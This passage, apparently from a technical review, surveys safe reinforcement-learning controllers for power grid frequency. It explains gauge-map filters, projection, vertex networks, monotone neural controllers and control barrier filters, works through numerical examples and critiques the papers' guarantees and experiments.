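In the example, the worst disturbance moves frequency by 0.02 × 3 = 0.06 Hz. At x = 0.4, the upper limit requires 0.392 + 0.02u + 0.06 ≤ 0.5, or u ≤ 2.4. The lower limit excludes no actions, so the safe range is [−3, 2.4]. At x = 0.5, the same calculation gives [−3, −2.5]. Every action is safe until the deviation reaches about 0.39 Hz, and the safe range shrinks quickly over the remaining 0.11 Hz.

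### The gauge map

An S-shaped function such as the hyperbolic tangent easily confines a neural network's outputs to a box in which every component lies between −1 and 1. Confining them to the polytope Ω(x) is harder because its shape changes at every time step, so Tabas and Zhang match each point of the box to one point of Ω(x).

They first shift Ω(x) by subtracting Kx from all its points. Since Kx is a safe action, the shifted set Q contains zero, and they prove that zero lies strictly inside Q whenever x lies strictly inside S. If Kx were on the edge of Ω(x) at such a state, the linear controller would overshoot the edge at a slightly larger state in the same direction, still within S. This would contradict the safety of Kx everywhere in S.

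The distance from zero to the edge of Q differs by direction, and the gauge function measures points relative to that distance:

γ(v) = the smallest λ ≥ 0 for which v lies in λQ

It equals 1 on the edge of Q, 0.5 halfway to the edge and 0 at the centre. If Q consists of all w with Fᵢw ≤ gᵢ for each i, then v lies in λQ exactly when Fᵢv ≤ λgᵢ for each i, and so

γ(v) = maxᵢ (Fᵢv / gᵢ)

This is one division per inequality, followed by picking the largest result. The gauge map then sends a network output v to

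G(v) = (‖v‖ / γ(v)) · v

where ‖v‖ is the largest absolute value among the components of v. The map keeps the direction of v and changes its length. An output that lies 30% of the way from the centre of the box to its edge lands 30% of the way from the centre of Q to its edge. Adding Kx back undoes the shift, which gives the complete policy, with ψ(x) for the output of the neural network:

π(x) = G(ψ(x)) + Kx

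At x = 0.4, Kx is −2.2, and the shifted set is [−0.8, 4.6]. A network output of 0.5 goes halfway towards 4.6, which is 2.3, and the action is 2.3 − 2.2 = 0.1 GW. The worst disturbance then takes frequency to 0.454 Hz. Elsewhere, the same output means something quite different:

| State x (Hz) | Safe actions (GW) | Kx | Action for output −0.5 | Action for output 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | [−3, 3] | 0 | −1.5 | 1.5 |
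| 0.4 | [−3, 2.4] | −2.2 | −2.6 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | [−3, −2.5] | −2.75 | −2.875 | −2.625 |

The network's output v lies in the box, so ‖v‖ is at most 1. The gauge of G(v) equals ‖v‖, so G(v) lies in Q, and adding Kx gives an action in Ω(x). The next state is then in S, so the same argument applies at the next step. The argument doesn't depend on the network's weights, so an untrained network is as safe as a trained one. The map is also one-to-one and covers all of Ω(x), so the restriction doesn't exclude any safe action.

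At run time, the controller evaluates the network, updates the right-hand sides of the inequalities for the measured state, takes a maximum, rescales and adds Kx. None of these steps requires a search, and the semidefinite program and the worst-case disturbances are handled beforehand. Similar methods have to search for a point inside Ω(x), but here Kx is such a point and takes only one matrix multiplication to compute. *Enforcing Hard Linear Constraints in Deep Learning Models with Decision Rules* (2025) generalizes the gauge map to problems where no such point is available.

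### How projection differs

As the table shows, projection changes only unsafe proposals, while the gauge map changes proposals across the whole range. When the safe set is an interval, projection clips an unsafe proposal to the nearest endpoint.

The two methods differ most during training. At x = 0.5, projection turns every proposal between −2.5 and 3 GW into −2.5 GW. All proposals in that interval, which covers 11/12 of the inverters' range, therefore produce the same outcome, which gives the learning algorithm no information about which way to adjust. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this action aliasing. If the designer treats the projection as part of the simulated grid, the critic, the network that estimates long-run reward, has to learn that many actions lead to the same result. If the projection is the last layer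 of the policy, the training signal passing through it loses the component perpendicular to the edge of the safe set. Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set*, derive the formula for this loss of signal. They also show that for methods that learn the value of each action, the safe action nearest to the preferred one may not be the best safe action.

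Markgraf and colleagues compared the two placements on a pendulum, a quadrotor, a navigation task and a building's energy system. With a deterministic policy, several runs failed to converge when the projection was part of the policy. Penalizing the distance between the proposed and projected actions solved this. With the penalty, making the projection part of the policy worked as well as or better than making it part of the environment, but needed 3 to 12 times the computation. *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that aliasing can stop learning altogether even when the filter is part of the environment.

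A one-to-one map avoids the problem. In *Excluding the Irrelevant*, Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues (2024) tested a map closely related to the gauge map, called the ray mask, which scales actions towards the centre of the safe set instead of towards Kx. In four control tasks, agents with the ray mask or one of two other masks learned faster and ended with higher rewards than an agent without a mask. None of the tasks involved a power grid, but two quadrotor tasks used invariant sets to define the safe actions.

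*Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that the ray mask weakens the training signal, though it does not remove it. In the example, a change of 0.1 in the network's output moves the action by 0.3 GW at x = 0 but by only 0.025 GW at x = 0.5. An S-shaped output function also flattens near −1 and 1, so the network learns slowly when its actions are close to the edge of the safe set. *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning* (2026) criticizes gauge-based layers for collapsing many points onto the edge. The criticism applies to layers that clip unbounded inputs, and Tabas and Zhang avoid the problem by confining the outputs to the box first.

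### Predictive filters and vertex networks

A predictive safety filter computes more at run time and less in advance than the gauge map. In *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018) use model predictive control, which plans several steps ahead with a model, to check whether a safe continuation exists after the proposed action. If none exists, the filter changes the action. Such a filter can handle nonlinear models and needs no large precomputed set, but it has to solve a planning problem before each action, and its guarantee is only as good as the model. In *Predictive control barrier functions*, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) warn that minor deviations from the model's assumptions can make the planning problem unsolvable, and they add a recovery procedure for that case. The gauge map has no such procedure. If a disturbance larger than W pushes the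 grid out of S, Ω(x) may be empty, leaving the formula undefined.

Vertex networks are the method most similar to the gauge map. Every point of a polytope is a weighted average of its corners, so in *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Control-Affine Systems with Vertex Networks* (2020), Zheng, Shi and colleagues have the neural network output one weight for each corner of the set of allowed actions. A softmax makes the weights positive and makes them sum to 1, so the weighted average of the corners is always an allowed action. The method needs no optimization once the corners are known, but finding them can take a lot of computation. For example, the power limits of 20 independent inverters are 40 inequalities that define a box with 2²⁰ corners, about a million. Zheng and colleagues tested the method on a pendulum, a mass on a spring and a hovercraft, where hand-written rules could find the corners.

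Their guarantee also covers only the next step, because it uses the acceptable states X instead of an invariant set. Suppose a rotor angle of up to 0.1 radians is acceptable, and a rotor at 0.09 radians is moving at 0.3 radians per second. In the model of Tabas and Zhang, its angle 0.05 seconds later is 0.105 radians whatever the inverters do, because their power changes the speed first and the angle only one step later. No action is safe in this state, even though the state itself is acceptable. In such cases, Zheng and colleagues take the action that brings the next state closest to the acceptable set. An invariant set excludes these states.

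In an earlier workshop paper, *A Set-Theoretic Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning in Power Systems*, Tabas and Zhang (2021) write the present state as a weighted average of the corners of the invariant set S and apply the same weights to actions that are safe at those corners. Because the model is linear and S is convex, the resulting action is also safe. The network proposes weights, and repeated projections adjust them until they reproduce the present state. This took 10 iterations on average at the start of training and 7 at the end. The test used 20 training runs on a single generator connected to a very large grid. The networks trained with a soft penalty broke limits in both training and testing.

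The workshop method excludes many safe actions. In the one-frequency example, x = 0.4 is 90% of the corner 0.5 plus 10% of the corner −0.5. The safe actions at those corners are [−3, −2.5] and [2.5, 3], so the method allows only [−2.45, −1.95], less than a tenth of the width of the true safe set [−3, 2.4]. At x = 0 it allows at most 0.25 GW in either direction, although up to 3 GW is safe. Tabas and Zhang found the smaller set adequate in their simulation, but the closed-form version allows the whole safe set and removes the iterations.

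An invariant set can also help a learner that has no filter during training. In *Control invariant set enhanced reinforcement learning for process control*, Bo, Yin and Liu (2023) start every training episode inside the set. If the agent leaves the set, they penalize it and return the system to its previous state. In operation, they check each action with a model of the system and retrain the agent immediately if the action would lead outside the set. If the agent still has no safe action after a maximum number of attempts, they take one from a stored table. They tested the method on a chemical reactor and assumed that the model is exact. Frequency control would leave only a fraction of a second for retraining, so such a controller would probably depend on the table.

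### The 9-bus experiment

Tabas and Zhang tested the closed-form filter on their version of the 9-bus system, which adds three controllable inverters to the three generators and three loads. The state therefore has six components and the action has three. The controller acts every 0.05 seconds, so the 200 training episodes of 100 steps covered less than 17 minutes of simulated grid time. They trained the controller with deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), which also trains an actor and a critic. The cost at each step was a weighted sum of squares, with weights of 1,000 on rotor angles, 10 on frequency deviations and 5 on inverter power.

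The first comparison was with the linear controller Kx, using the same S. The learned policy accumulated less cost over several test runs with random disturbances, all from one fixed initial state. Both controllers are safe by construction, so this improvement did not weaken the safety guarantee. But Kx is a weak baseline for cost, because the semidefinite program was set up to find a K that makes S large. For a linear model with quadratic costs, the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR) is the lowest-cost controller as long as no limit interferes and the disturbances are independent from one step to the next. Neither condition holds exactly on this grid, but an LQR controller behind the same filter would have been a harder test of what the neural network adds.

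The second comparison was with a neural network trained under a soft penalty. Its outputs stayed within the inverters' power limits, but only the penalty discouraged violations of the limits on the grid's state. Rotor angles were limited to 0.1 radians (5.7 degrees). The network with the filter stayed within this limit from the first episode, while the penalized network exceeded it early on and learned to stay within it by the end of training. In testing, with the same starting state and disturbances for both, the penalized network broke the limits again and the filtered policy did not. Tabas and Zhang had tuned the penalty weight by hand to make the comparison fair. However, the filtered policy also had the advantage of starting with a sensible controller, because it contains Kx, whereas the penalized network had to learn everything from scratch.

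These results are example trajectories. One failure is enough to show that safe behaviour in training does not ensure safe behaviour in testing, but Tabas and Zhang do not report how often the penalized network failed, how large the average cost saving was, or how much either varies between training runs. The rotor angle limit is the only state limit they give a number for, and they report neither nadir nor RoCoF.

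The simulation is also not independent evidence that the filter is safe. Its disturbances come from the set W that the proof assumes, and Tabas and Zhang describe no grid model other than the linear one, so a violation would have meant a programming error. The disturbances were mild as well. Each load follows the rule

dₜ₊₁ = αdₜ + (1 − α)d̂

where d̂ is a random point in W and α lies between 0 and 1. This averages many random values, so the load seldom comes near its extremes. If the program draws a new d̂ at every step and α is 0.9, for instance, the typical disturbance is about 13% of the maximum. The proof covers the worst case, but the experiment hardly visits it.

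### Exactly what the theorem promises

The main theorem is that, for states in the interior of S, the policy is safe, has a closed form, is differentiable and can approximate any safe policy. On the edge of S, Kx may lie on the edge of Ω(x), and the gauge function can then require division by zero. In the example with K = −5, Kx at x = 0.5 is −2.5, the upper end of the safe interval. Choosing K = −5.5 leaves some room on both sides, so the formula works at the edge too. If the grid starts in the interior, it stays there as long as the network's outputs are strictly between −1 and 1. If rounding does bring it to the edge, the controller can fall back on Kx, which is safe everywhere in S.

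The differentiability result is also slightly weaker than stated. The proof shows only that the gauge function has subgradients, which stand in for the slope at points where a function has a kink. The policy has a kink where the network output is zero. At x = 0.4, for example, the action changes by 4.6 GW per unit of output when the output is positive and by 0.8 GW when it is negative. The formula gives 0/0 at zero, so a programmer has to set G(0) = 0 by hand. Many neural networks, including the ones in this experiment, have similar kinks in their hidden layers and train without difficulty. The gap therefore matters more for the theorem's wording than for its use, and it doesn't affect safety.

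A third claim, that the learned policy does no worse than Kx, is guaranteed only for the best policy of this form, and only on average over the disturbances used in training. The guarantee holds because an output of zero in every state reproduces Kx exactly. DDPG may not find the best policy, and a badly trained network can do worse than Kx while remaining safe. An operator can compare the two after training and keep the one that performs better.

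Tabas and Zhang call their method computationally efficient but give no run times. Ordinary software can solve a projection with three unknowns in far less than the 50 milliseconds between decisions, so either filter would be fast enough in operation on this test grid. The closed form probably saves more time in training, which also requires differentiating through the filter many thousands of times, and on devices with small processors.

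The guarantee depends on A, B, E, U and W, some of which change when inertia or headroom changes. Tabas and Zhang leave changes in the network's layout to future work.

### Larger grids

Finding S takes more computation than any other part of the method. The classical algorithm starts with all acceptable states and removes those from which no allowed action can keep the next state acceptable under every disturbance. It then repeats this with the smaller set as the target until the set stops shrinking. Each round has to eliminate the control actions from a list of inequalities, which can make the list much longer. Eliminating a single action from 100 inequalities can leave as many as 2,500, although many are usually redundant. The number of dimensions also grows with the network, from six on the 9-bus system to 20 on the 39-bus system. The semidefinite program keeps the list at a fixed length,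 which reduces the computation but may leave out safe states. Tabas and Zhang tried it on only three generators.

Tabas and Zhang had proposed a remedy a year earlier in *Consensus-Based Set-Theoretic Control in Power Systems* (2020), which gives every generator its own two-dimensional set of angles and frequencies. The method treats the behaviour of a generator's neighbours as an additional disturbance, and the neighbours' own sets limit its size. The sets therefore depend on one another, and the algorithm finds them by consensus. Each generator computes its set from the ranges its neighbours currently allow, passes on its own range, and recomputes until the ranges agree. Tabas and Zhang prove that this converges if the time step is short enough. On a 9-bus system it took three or four rounds, and 20 inequalities described each set.

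This paper involves no learning. A small model predictive controller at each generator picks the action from its local safe set that minimizes its objective. The test was harder than the later one because the disturbance was chosen using the state and control action of one generator, and always pushed that generator towards its limits of 10 degrees and 0.6 Hz. Runs started on the edge of the invariant set and lasted two seconds. The set-based controller kept the system inside the set in every run. An LQR controller and a predictive controller that predicted one step ahead without an invariant set both let the system leave the safe region in every run.

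Splitting the grid in this way makes the guarantee more conservative. Each generator must withstand all its neighbours being at their worst angles and all their inverters adding to the disturbance, which the real controllers would never do. Where connections are strong, this worst-case disturbance can exceed the local inverter's power. The local set is then empty and the algorithm fails, even though a coordinated controller might have kept the grid safe.

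In return, each controller needs only its own generator's angle and frequency. The gain matrix K in the later filter generally combines the angles and frequencies of all generators, so these measurements must reach every inverter within each 0.05-second step. A local version of the gauge map would avoid this communication, and with one inverter per generator, its safe action set would be an interval, as in the one-frequency example. Tabas and Zhang list decentralized control as the other main extension still to be developed.

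## Neural controllers with stability and frequency limits built into their structure

The gauge map requires an invariant set for the whole grid and measurements from every generator. Other researchers start from the swing equation and derive a condition that each bus's controller can meet with little or no outside information. They then design neural networks that meet this condition for any weights. The grid model also does not need to be linearized.

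### Stability from a monotone response

The simplest such condition comes from Cui and colleagues. Each inverter measures only the frequency at its own bus. Its power must be zero when the frequency deviation is zero and must never increase as frequency rises. Droop control meets this condition with a straight line, but many nonlinear curves do too.

The model is that of Tabas and Zhang, except that the power on a line depends on the sine of the angle between its ends:

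Mᵢ dωᵢ/dt = −Dᵢωᵢ − Σⱼ cᵢⱼ sin(θᵢ − θⱼ) + uᵢ + pᵢ

Here θᵢ is the voltage angle at bus i, cᵢⱼ is again the strength of the line to bus j, and pᵢ is the uncontrolled generation at the bus minus its demand. The numerical examples below give ωᵢ in hertz. A line carries more power as the angle difference between its two ends grows, up to 90 degrees. Beyond that it carries less, and the two ends can lose synchronism.

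The stability proof uses a Lyapunov function, a measure of how far the grid is from rest:

V = ½ Σᵢ Mᵢ(ωᵢ − ω*)² + W(θ)

The first term is kinetic energy relative to ω*, the common frequency deviation at which the grid settles. W is the energy stored in the lines. It is zero at rest and positive elsewhere, as long as all connected buses are less than 90 degrees apart. The argument then has three steps:

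1. Line flows only move energy between the two terms, so they cancel when one differentiates V. What remains is dV/dt = −Σ Dᵢ(ωᵢ − ω*)² + Σ (ωᵢ − ω*)(uᵢ(ωᵢ) − uᵢ(ω*)).
2. The first sum lowers V because damping is positive.
3. When ωᵢ is above ω*, a monotone controller delivers no more power than it does at ω*. When ωᵢ is below ω*, it delivers no less. The second sum is therefore never positive, and V falls.

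V can stop falling for an instant, just as a pendulum loses no energy to friction at the end of its swing. Cui and colleagues add a small term to V that removes these pauses, and prove that the grid converges exponentially to equilibrium.

The proof assumes that inertia, damping and line strengths are positive but does not use their values. Stability therefore still holds when inertia changes, whereas the precomputed invariant set does not remain valid. Stability also holds when inverters saturate, since a response that flattens at the power limit is still monotone. However, the theorem is slightly too broad, because it covers every starting state in which the angles of connected buses differ by less than 90 degrees, whatever their frequencies. A fast enough rotor would push the angle difference past 90 degrees, where V no longer measures distance from rest, so the starting energy must also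 be limited.

To build a monotone network, Cui and colleagues add up simple functions that are zero up to some frequency and rise in a straight line after it:

f(ω) = Σⱼ aⱼ max(0, ω − kⱼ), with 0 = k₁ ≤ k₂ ≤ …

The inverter withdraws power f(ω) when frequency is high, and a mirrored function handles low frequency. The slope after each kink is the sum of the weights aⱼ so far, so the response is monotone if none of these sums is negative. With a₁ = 1, a₂ = 4 and kinks at 0 and 0.1 Hz, the inverter withdraws 1 GW per hertz up to 0.1 Hz and 5 GW for each hertz beyond that, for a total of 0.6 GW at a deviation of 0.2 Hz. Training adjusts the slopes directly and keeps them non-negative, so the response stays monotone after every update. With enough kinks, the network can approximate any monotone response through zero, and the experiments used 20 neurons.

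The training program contains the grid equations, so it can calculate how each weight affects the whole simulated trajectory. Training took 18 minutes, compared with 70 for a standard method that estimates the effect from trial runs. An inaccurate grid model would make the learned response less economical but not unstable.

Cui and colleagues tested the controllers on the 39-bus system, with more detailed generator models than those used in the proof. An ordinary neural network whose training cost had converged caused large, unstable oscillations, possibly because its two-second training episodes were too short to penalize oscillations that build up slowly. The monotone network remained stable, and its average cost was 11% lower than that of the best linear droop. After a sudden rise in load, the largest frequency deviation was about the same as with droop, but the inverters used less power.

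Like droop, a monotone response leaves frequency away from nominal after a lasting disturbance. In *Stable Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Frequency Control*, Jiang, Cui and colleagues (2022) combine a learned response with integral control, which keeps adjusting power until the deviation is gone. Their controller restores nominal frequency at the lowest generation cost and is also proven stable.

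### Why a stable grid can cross a frequency limit

An inverter that does nothing meets the monotone condition, because a flat response never increases. The condition therefore cannot guarantee any particular frequency limit.

The Lyapunov function does give some bound. The kinetic energy of one bus cannot exceed the total energy V₀ just after the disturbance, so

|ωᵢ − ω*| ≤ √(2V₀/Mᵢ)

This bound depends on the size of the disturbance and may lie far outside the operator's limits. For the same energy, halving the inertia at a bus widens the bound by 41%. A single bus can also speed up while the total energy falls, because energy stored in the lines can flow into its rotor.

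### A bound that tightens near the limit

*Distributed Transient Frequency Control for Power Networks with Stability and Performance Guarantees* (Zhang and Cortés, 2018) presents a hand-designed controller that is stable and respects frequency limits. *Reinforcement Learning for Distributed Transient Frequency Control with Stability and Safety Guarantees* (Yuan, Zhao and Cortés, 2022; journal version 2024) builds the same stability and frequency conditions into a neural network.

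The frequency condition uses the control power that would hold the frequency at bus i still:

qᵢ = Dᵢωᵢ + Σⱼ cᵢⱼ sin(θᵢ − θⱼ) − pᵢ

The swing equation then becomes Mᵢ dωᵢ/dt = uᵢ − qᵢ. Let ω̄ be the upper frequency limit and ω̂ a lower threshold at which the controller starts to act. Above the threshold, the action must satisfy

uᵢ ≤ qᵢ + α(ω̄ − ωᵢ)/(ωᵢ − ω̂)

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The fraction is the largest power surplus that may still push frequency up. It is unlimited at the threshold and zero at the limit. A mirrored condition applies to low frequency.

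Suppose the limit is 0.2 Hz above nominal, the threshold is 0.1 Hz and α(s) = 2s, with power in gigawatts. The last column assumes that, without control, the bus would have a surplus of 1 GW (qᵢ = −1):

| Deviation (Hz) | Surplus permitted (GW) | Highest permitted action (GW) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | 18 | 17 |
| 0.15 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.19 | 0.22 | −0.78 |
| 0.20 | 0 | −1 |

The condition barely constrains the inverter at 0.15 Hz, but at 0.19 Hz the inverter has to withdraw at least 0.78 GW. The condition is a control barrier function in continuous time, where h is the distance from the limit.

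The condition does not depend on inertia. At the upper frequency limit, the permitted power surplus is zero, so frequency cannot rise further, however low the inertia is. This holds only for a controller that reacts continuously, so a digital controller would have to act more often as inertia falls.

### Budgets for the stability condition

For stability, Yuan and colleagues use almost the same energy function as Cui and colleagues, and they include the limit on starting energy. Their controller does nothing between its lower and upper thresholds. The grid therefore has to settle where it would without control, at ω∞ = Σpᵢ/ΣDᵢ, and the energy changes at the rate

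dV/dt = Σᵢ [−Dᵢ(ωᵢ − ω∞)² + (ωᵢ − ω∞)uᵢ]

Zhang and Cortés keep every bracket at or below zero by never letting an inverter push its own bus further from ω∞. This is stricter than necessary, because only the sum has to be negative. Yuan and colleagues therefore give each bus a budget bᵢ and require

(ωᵢ − ω∞)uᵢ ≤ D̃ᵢ(ωᵢ − ω∞)² + bᵢ, with Σbᵢ = 0

where D̃ᵢ is positive and smaller than the damping Dᵢ. A bus with a positive budget may break its own stability condition, and buses with negative budgets have to meet a stricter one. The budgets cancel when one adds up the conditions, so the total energy still falls.

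The buses can make the budgets sum to zero without a central computer. Each bus has a number ξᵢ, which training chooses, and sends it to its neighbours. In the simplest version, where all lines have equal weight, the budget is

bᵢ = Σⱼ (ξᵢ − ξⱼ)

The sum covers only active lines, meaning those whose two ends are both outside their thresholds. In matrix form, b = Lξ, where L is the Laplacian of the graph formed by the active lines. Each diagonal entry of L is the number of active lines at that bus, and each off-diagonal entry is −1 if an active line connects the two buses and 0 otherwise. Every active line adds ξᵢ − ξⱼ to one bus's budget and subtracts the same amount from the other's, so the budgets always sum to zero. For three buses in a row with ξ = (3, 1, 0) and both lines active, the budgets are 2, −1 and −1. If the third bus returns inside its thresholds, its line is no longer active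 and the budgets become 2, −2 and 0.

Fixed budgets would not work because a fixed negative budget would require an ever larger action as ωᵢ approaches ω∞, when the controller should be switching off. The changing budgets reach zero before that happens.

The theorem also limits the size of each budget to D̃ᵢ times the squared distance between ω∞ and the nearer threshold. If D̃ᵢ is 1 GW per hertz, Dᵢ is 1.1, ω∞ is zero and the threshold is 0.1 Hz, the largest budget is 0.01. At a deviation of 0.15 Hz, the bus's own stability condition would let it add up to 0.165 GW. With the largest positive budget, it may add up to 0.217 GW, and with the largest negative budget, only 0.083 GW.

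All three figures are limits on pushing frequency the wrong way. A bus with no power to offer meets its stability condition even without a budget, because uᵢ = 0 satisfies it, although Yuan and colleagues justify budgets by citing buses that cope less well with disturbances. The cap keeps this true under a negative budget, so the stability condition never requires a stronger neighbour to act. Budgets mainly let an inverter add power while its own frequency is high, which can help if a neighbour is short of power.

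### Clipping the learned function

The neural network learns a function f of the local frequency that is zero between the thresholds. It need not be monotone. Let ū be the stricter of the stability and frequency bounds. When frequency is high, the action is

uᵢ = f(ωᵢ) − max(0, f(ωᵢ) − ū)

If f is below the bound ū, the second term is zero and the action is f; otherwise the formula subtracts the excess and the action is ū. At 0.19 Hz in the table, a proposal of −0.5 GW becomes −0.78 GW, while one of −0.9 GW is unchanged. For low frequency, the formula raises proposals that are too small.

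With one action per bus, this is the same as projection, which usually weakens the training signal. But here training also adjusts α, the thresholds and ξᵢ, all of which shape the bound, so the controller can still learn something when the bound is active.

Wherever the bounds are inactive, the action depends only on the local frequency, so the formula cannot represent a policy that also responds to line flows there. Yuan and colleagues' statement that the formula can approximate any sufficiently smooth policy in the permitted region is therefore too broad.

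### The 39-bus experiment

Yuan and colleagues treated each of the 39 buses as an area with its own generation, load and controller. The frequency limits were 59.8 and 60.2 Hz. In the 50-second test simulation, bus 38 lost its entire net power injection for two seconds. The cost function combined squared frequency deviations, with a weight of 40, and squared control power. Training consisted of 200 rounds, each with 50 four-second episodes, and used the same disturbance as the test.

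| Controller | Stable | Within limits | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues, without power limits | Yes | No | 0.9510 |
| Zhang and Cortés | Yes | Yes | 2.2054 |
| Yuan and colleagues | Yes | Yes | 1.1628 |
| Yuan and colleagues, location uncertain in training | Yes | Yes | 1.1721 |

The learned safe controller had a 47% lower cost than the hand-designed one and a 22% higher cost than the monotone network, which crossed the frequency limit. In the last row, the training disturbance could occur at any of four buses, including bus 38. This raised the cost by less than 1%, but the controller was not tested with a disturbance at a bus left out of training.

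The ranking of the two learned controllers is fragile. In a September 2022 manuscript, Yuan and colleagues reported costs of 1.0436 for their own controller and 1.1547 for the monotone one, so safety did not seem to raise the cost. That manuscript used longer episodes, fewer training rounds and a lower learning rate than the January 2024 revision, in which the order reversed. Both versions report about half the cost of Zhang and Cortés's controller, but that baseline was easy to beat on cost because it uses hand-picked settings and acts only when the frequency condition requires it. Yuan and colleagues do not report a run with all budgets at zero, so the experiment cannot show how much of the reduction comes from the budgets rather than from training.

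In a further test with random errors of up to 0.05 Hz in the frequency measurements, the nadir fell slightly below the lower limit. Penalizing rapid changes in control power during training smoothed the response but did not prevent the violation. One remedy would be to tighten the controller's limits to about 59.85 and 60.15 Hz, which would narrow the operating band by a quarter.

### Unlimited power, short disturbances and known injections

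The frequency guarantee from Yuan and colleagues covers disturbances of any size but assumes unlimited control power. Real inverters have limited headroom. In the table's example, an inverter that can withdraw only 0.5 GW leaves a surplus of 0.5 GW at the limit, so frequency keeps rising. Stability depends less on headroom, because an action closer to zero still meets the stability condition. Zhang and Cortés calculate how much power their controller can require when the starting state is uncertain, which an engineer could compare with the available headroom. They also show that every bus with a guaranteed frequency range needs its own controllable power.

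Mo and Liu (2025), in *Distributed Frequency Control for Multi-Area Power Systems Considering Transient Frequency Safety*, criticize the method of Yuan and colleagues for ignoring capacity limits and not restoring nominal frequency. Their controller involves no learning. One layer steers generation towards the cheapest way of restoring frequency, and a second clips the first layer's output to satisfy both the frequency condition and the capacity limits. If the two conflict, the controller enforces the capacity limits and the frequency guarantee fails, so their theorem assumes that every area always has enough capacity. In a 15-minute simulation of three areas, frequency stayed between 49.9 and 50.1 Hz despite a 5% error in predicted net load and changes in inertia to between 60% and 150% of its original value.

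The second assumption, that the disturbance ends in finite time, rules out a typical power station failure unless another source replaces the lost power. If 1.8 GW is missing permanently and damping is 0.5 GW per hertz, ω∞ is 3.6 Hz below nominal. The theorem requires ω∞ to lie between the controller's thresholds, so its proof of stability does not apply. The frequency condition can still hold, but only while the inverters keep supplying the missing power.

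The stability proof does not fully cover even a short disturbance. It applies only if, when the disturbance ends, the grid's energy is low enough and the phase angles of connected buses differ by less than 90 degrees. The frequency limits do not ensure this. Two buses at 59.8 and 60.2 Hz drift apart by 0.4 cycles per second, so their phase angles can go from equal to 90 degrees apart in about 0.6 seconds, well within the two-second test disturbance. The lines normally pull the buses back together, as they evidently did in the simulation, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

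Finally, the controller needs to know pᵢ, the uncontrolled generation minus demand at its bus, including the disturbance. It can measure line flows directly, but demand and small solar plants are harder to track second by second. Errors in pᵢ weaken the guarantee gradually, because the required action keeps growing as frequency moves further past the limit. With the settings in the table, an error of 0.1 GW lets frequency exceed the limit by at most 0.005 Hz. Missing a 1 GW change lets it exceed the limit by up to 0.1 Hz, and with an error of 2 GW there is no bound. A controller could instead infer pᵢ from RoCoF, but the frequency guarantee would then depend again on knowing the inertia.

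*Stability-Constrained Imitation Learning for Performance-Guaranteed Neural Feedback Frequency Control in Microgrids* trains a neural network to control a wind turbine's frequency response without measuring the disturbance. First, an optimizer is given each simulated disturbance and calculates the turbine response that requires the least effort. The network then learns to copy these responses from local measurements of frequency, the state of a diesel generator and the turbine's rotor speed. Training also enforces matrix inequalities that ensure a Lyapunov function decreases for a simplified grid model. In a detailed simulation of a small grid, a 0.75 MW imbalance lowered frequency to 59.35 Hz without the controller and to about 59.5 Hz, the chosen limit, with it. The inequalities enforce only stability, however, and some runs on the simplified model slightly crossed the frequency limit because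 the network copied the optimizer imperfectly.

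## A barrier filter that adapts to changing inertia

A grid's inertia changes from hour to hour as power stations start and stop, and nobody knows how large the next outage will be. *AdapSafe* (Wan, Sun and colleagues, 2023) describes a controller designed for these conditions, partly in response to the British blackout of August 2019. A neural network calculates how much power renewable plants should add, and a control barrier function corrects that amount if it is unsafe. A statistical model estimates the errors in the grid equations used for the correction. Meta-learning, which trains one network on many related tasks, adapts the network's output to new conditions. The test case is a one-area model of the British grid in 2030.

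### The smallest sufficient correction

The model is the swing equation with the control power split in two:

M dω/dt = −Dω + P + u′ + c − L

Here P is the extra power from governors, u′ the network's proposed action, c the filter's correction and L the lost generation. Another equation makes P respond to frequency with a delay and a gain of 1/R, where R is the droop coefficient. As printed, that equation makes governors cut their output when frequency falls, which must be a sign error. The network takes ω and P as inputs.

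Frequency may fall at most 0.8 Hz below nominal, so the barrier function is h = ω + 0.8. In continuous time the barrier condition limits how fast h may shrink, and the filter solves

minimize c² subject to dω/dt ≥ −αh and uₘᵢₙ ≤ u′ + c ≤ uₘₐₓ

This is a quadratic program, an optimization with a squared objective and linear constraints. The parameter α has the same role as η in the discrete condition, and for time steps of length τ the two are related by η = ατ. Since there is only one action, one can also solve the program by hand. The total power u′ + c must be at least

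L − P + Dω − Mαh

Wan and colleagues give no units for their parameters. If power is in gigawatts and frequency in hertz, M lies between 3 and 5, which corresponds to 75 to 125 GVA·s of stored energy. With M = 4, D = 0.5, α = 1 and a loss of 2.2 GW, if governors have added 0.8 GW and frequency is 0.6 Hz below nominal, the inverters must deliver at least 2.2 − 0.8 − 0.3 − 0.8 = 0.3 GW. If the network's output is 0.1 GW, the filter adds 0.2 GW, and if it is 0.5 GW, the filter leaves it unchanged.

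Wan and colleagues also tried a reciprocal barrier function B, which grows without bound as the state approaches the limit, and restricted how fast it may grow. If B = 1/h and its growth rate cannot exceed βh, the condition becomes dω/dt ≥ −βh³. The permitted rate of fall therefore shrinks much faster near the limit than under the ordinary condition. Once frequency has crossed the limit, the reciprocal function no longer works, whereas the ordinary condition requires frequency to rise again.

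### When no action is sufficient

If the required power exceeds uₘₐₓ, the program has no solution. Wan and colleagues expect this in extreme cases and add a slack variable ε, changing the objective to c² + ε². As printed, however, ε appears only in the objective, not in the constraint, so the best choice is always ε = 0 and the program still has no solution in those cases.

The constraint was presumably meant to read dω/dt ≥ −αh − ε. But then the objective must also be wrong, because it penalizes breaking the condition and correcting the action equally. With M = 4, each gigawatt of correction changes the rate of fall by only 0.25 Hz per second, so the program would cover 16/17 of any shortfall with slack and 1/17 with power. In the example, it would add 0.012 GW instead of 0.2 GW. The filtered controllers did far better than this in the experiments, so the software probably gives slack a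 much larger weight.

*End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions* (Cheng, Orosz and colleagues, 2019) proposed the type of filter that AdapSafe builds on. The filter penalizes slack ε by Kε, with a very large K. Because this penalty is linear, the program uses no slack as long as some action satisfies the condition. A squared penalty, however large its weight, leaves a little slack whenever the filter has to correct the action.

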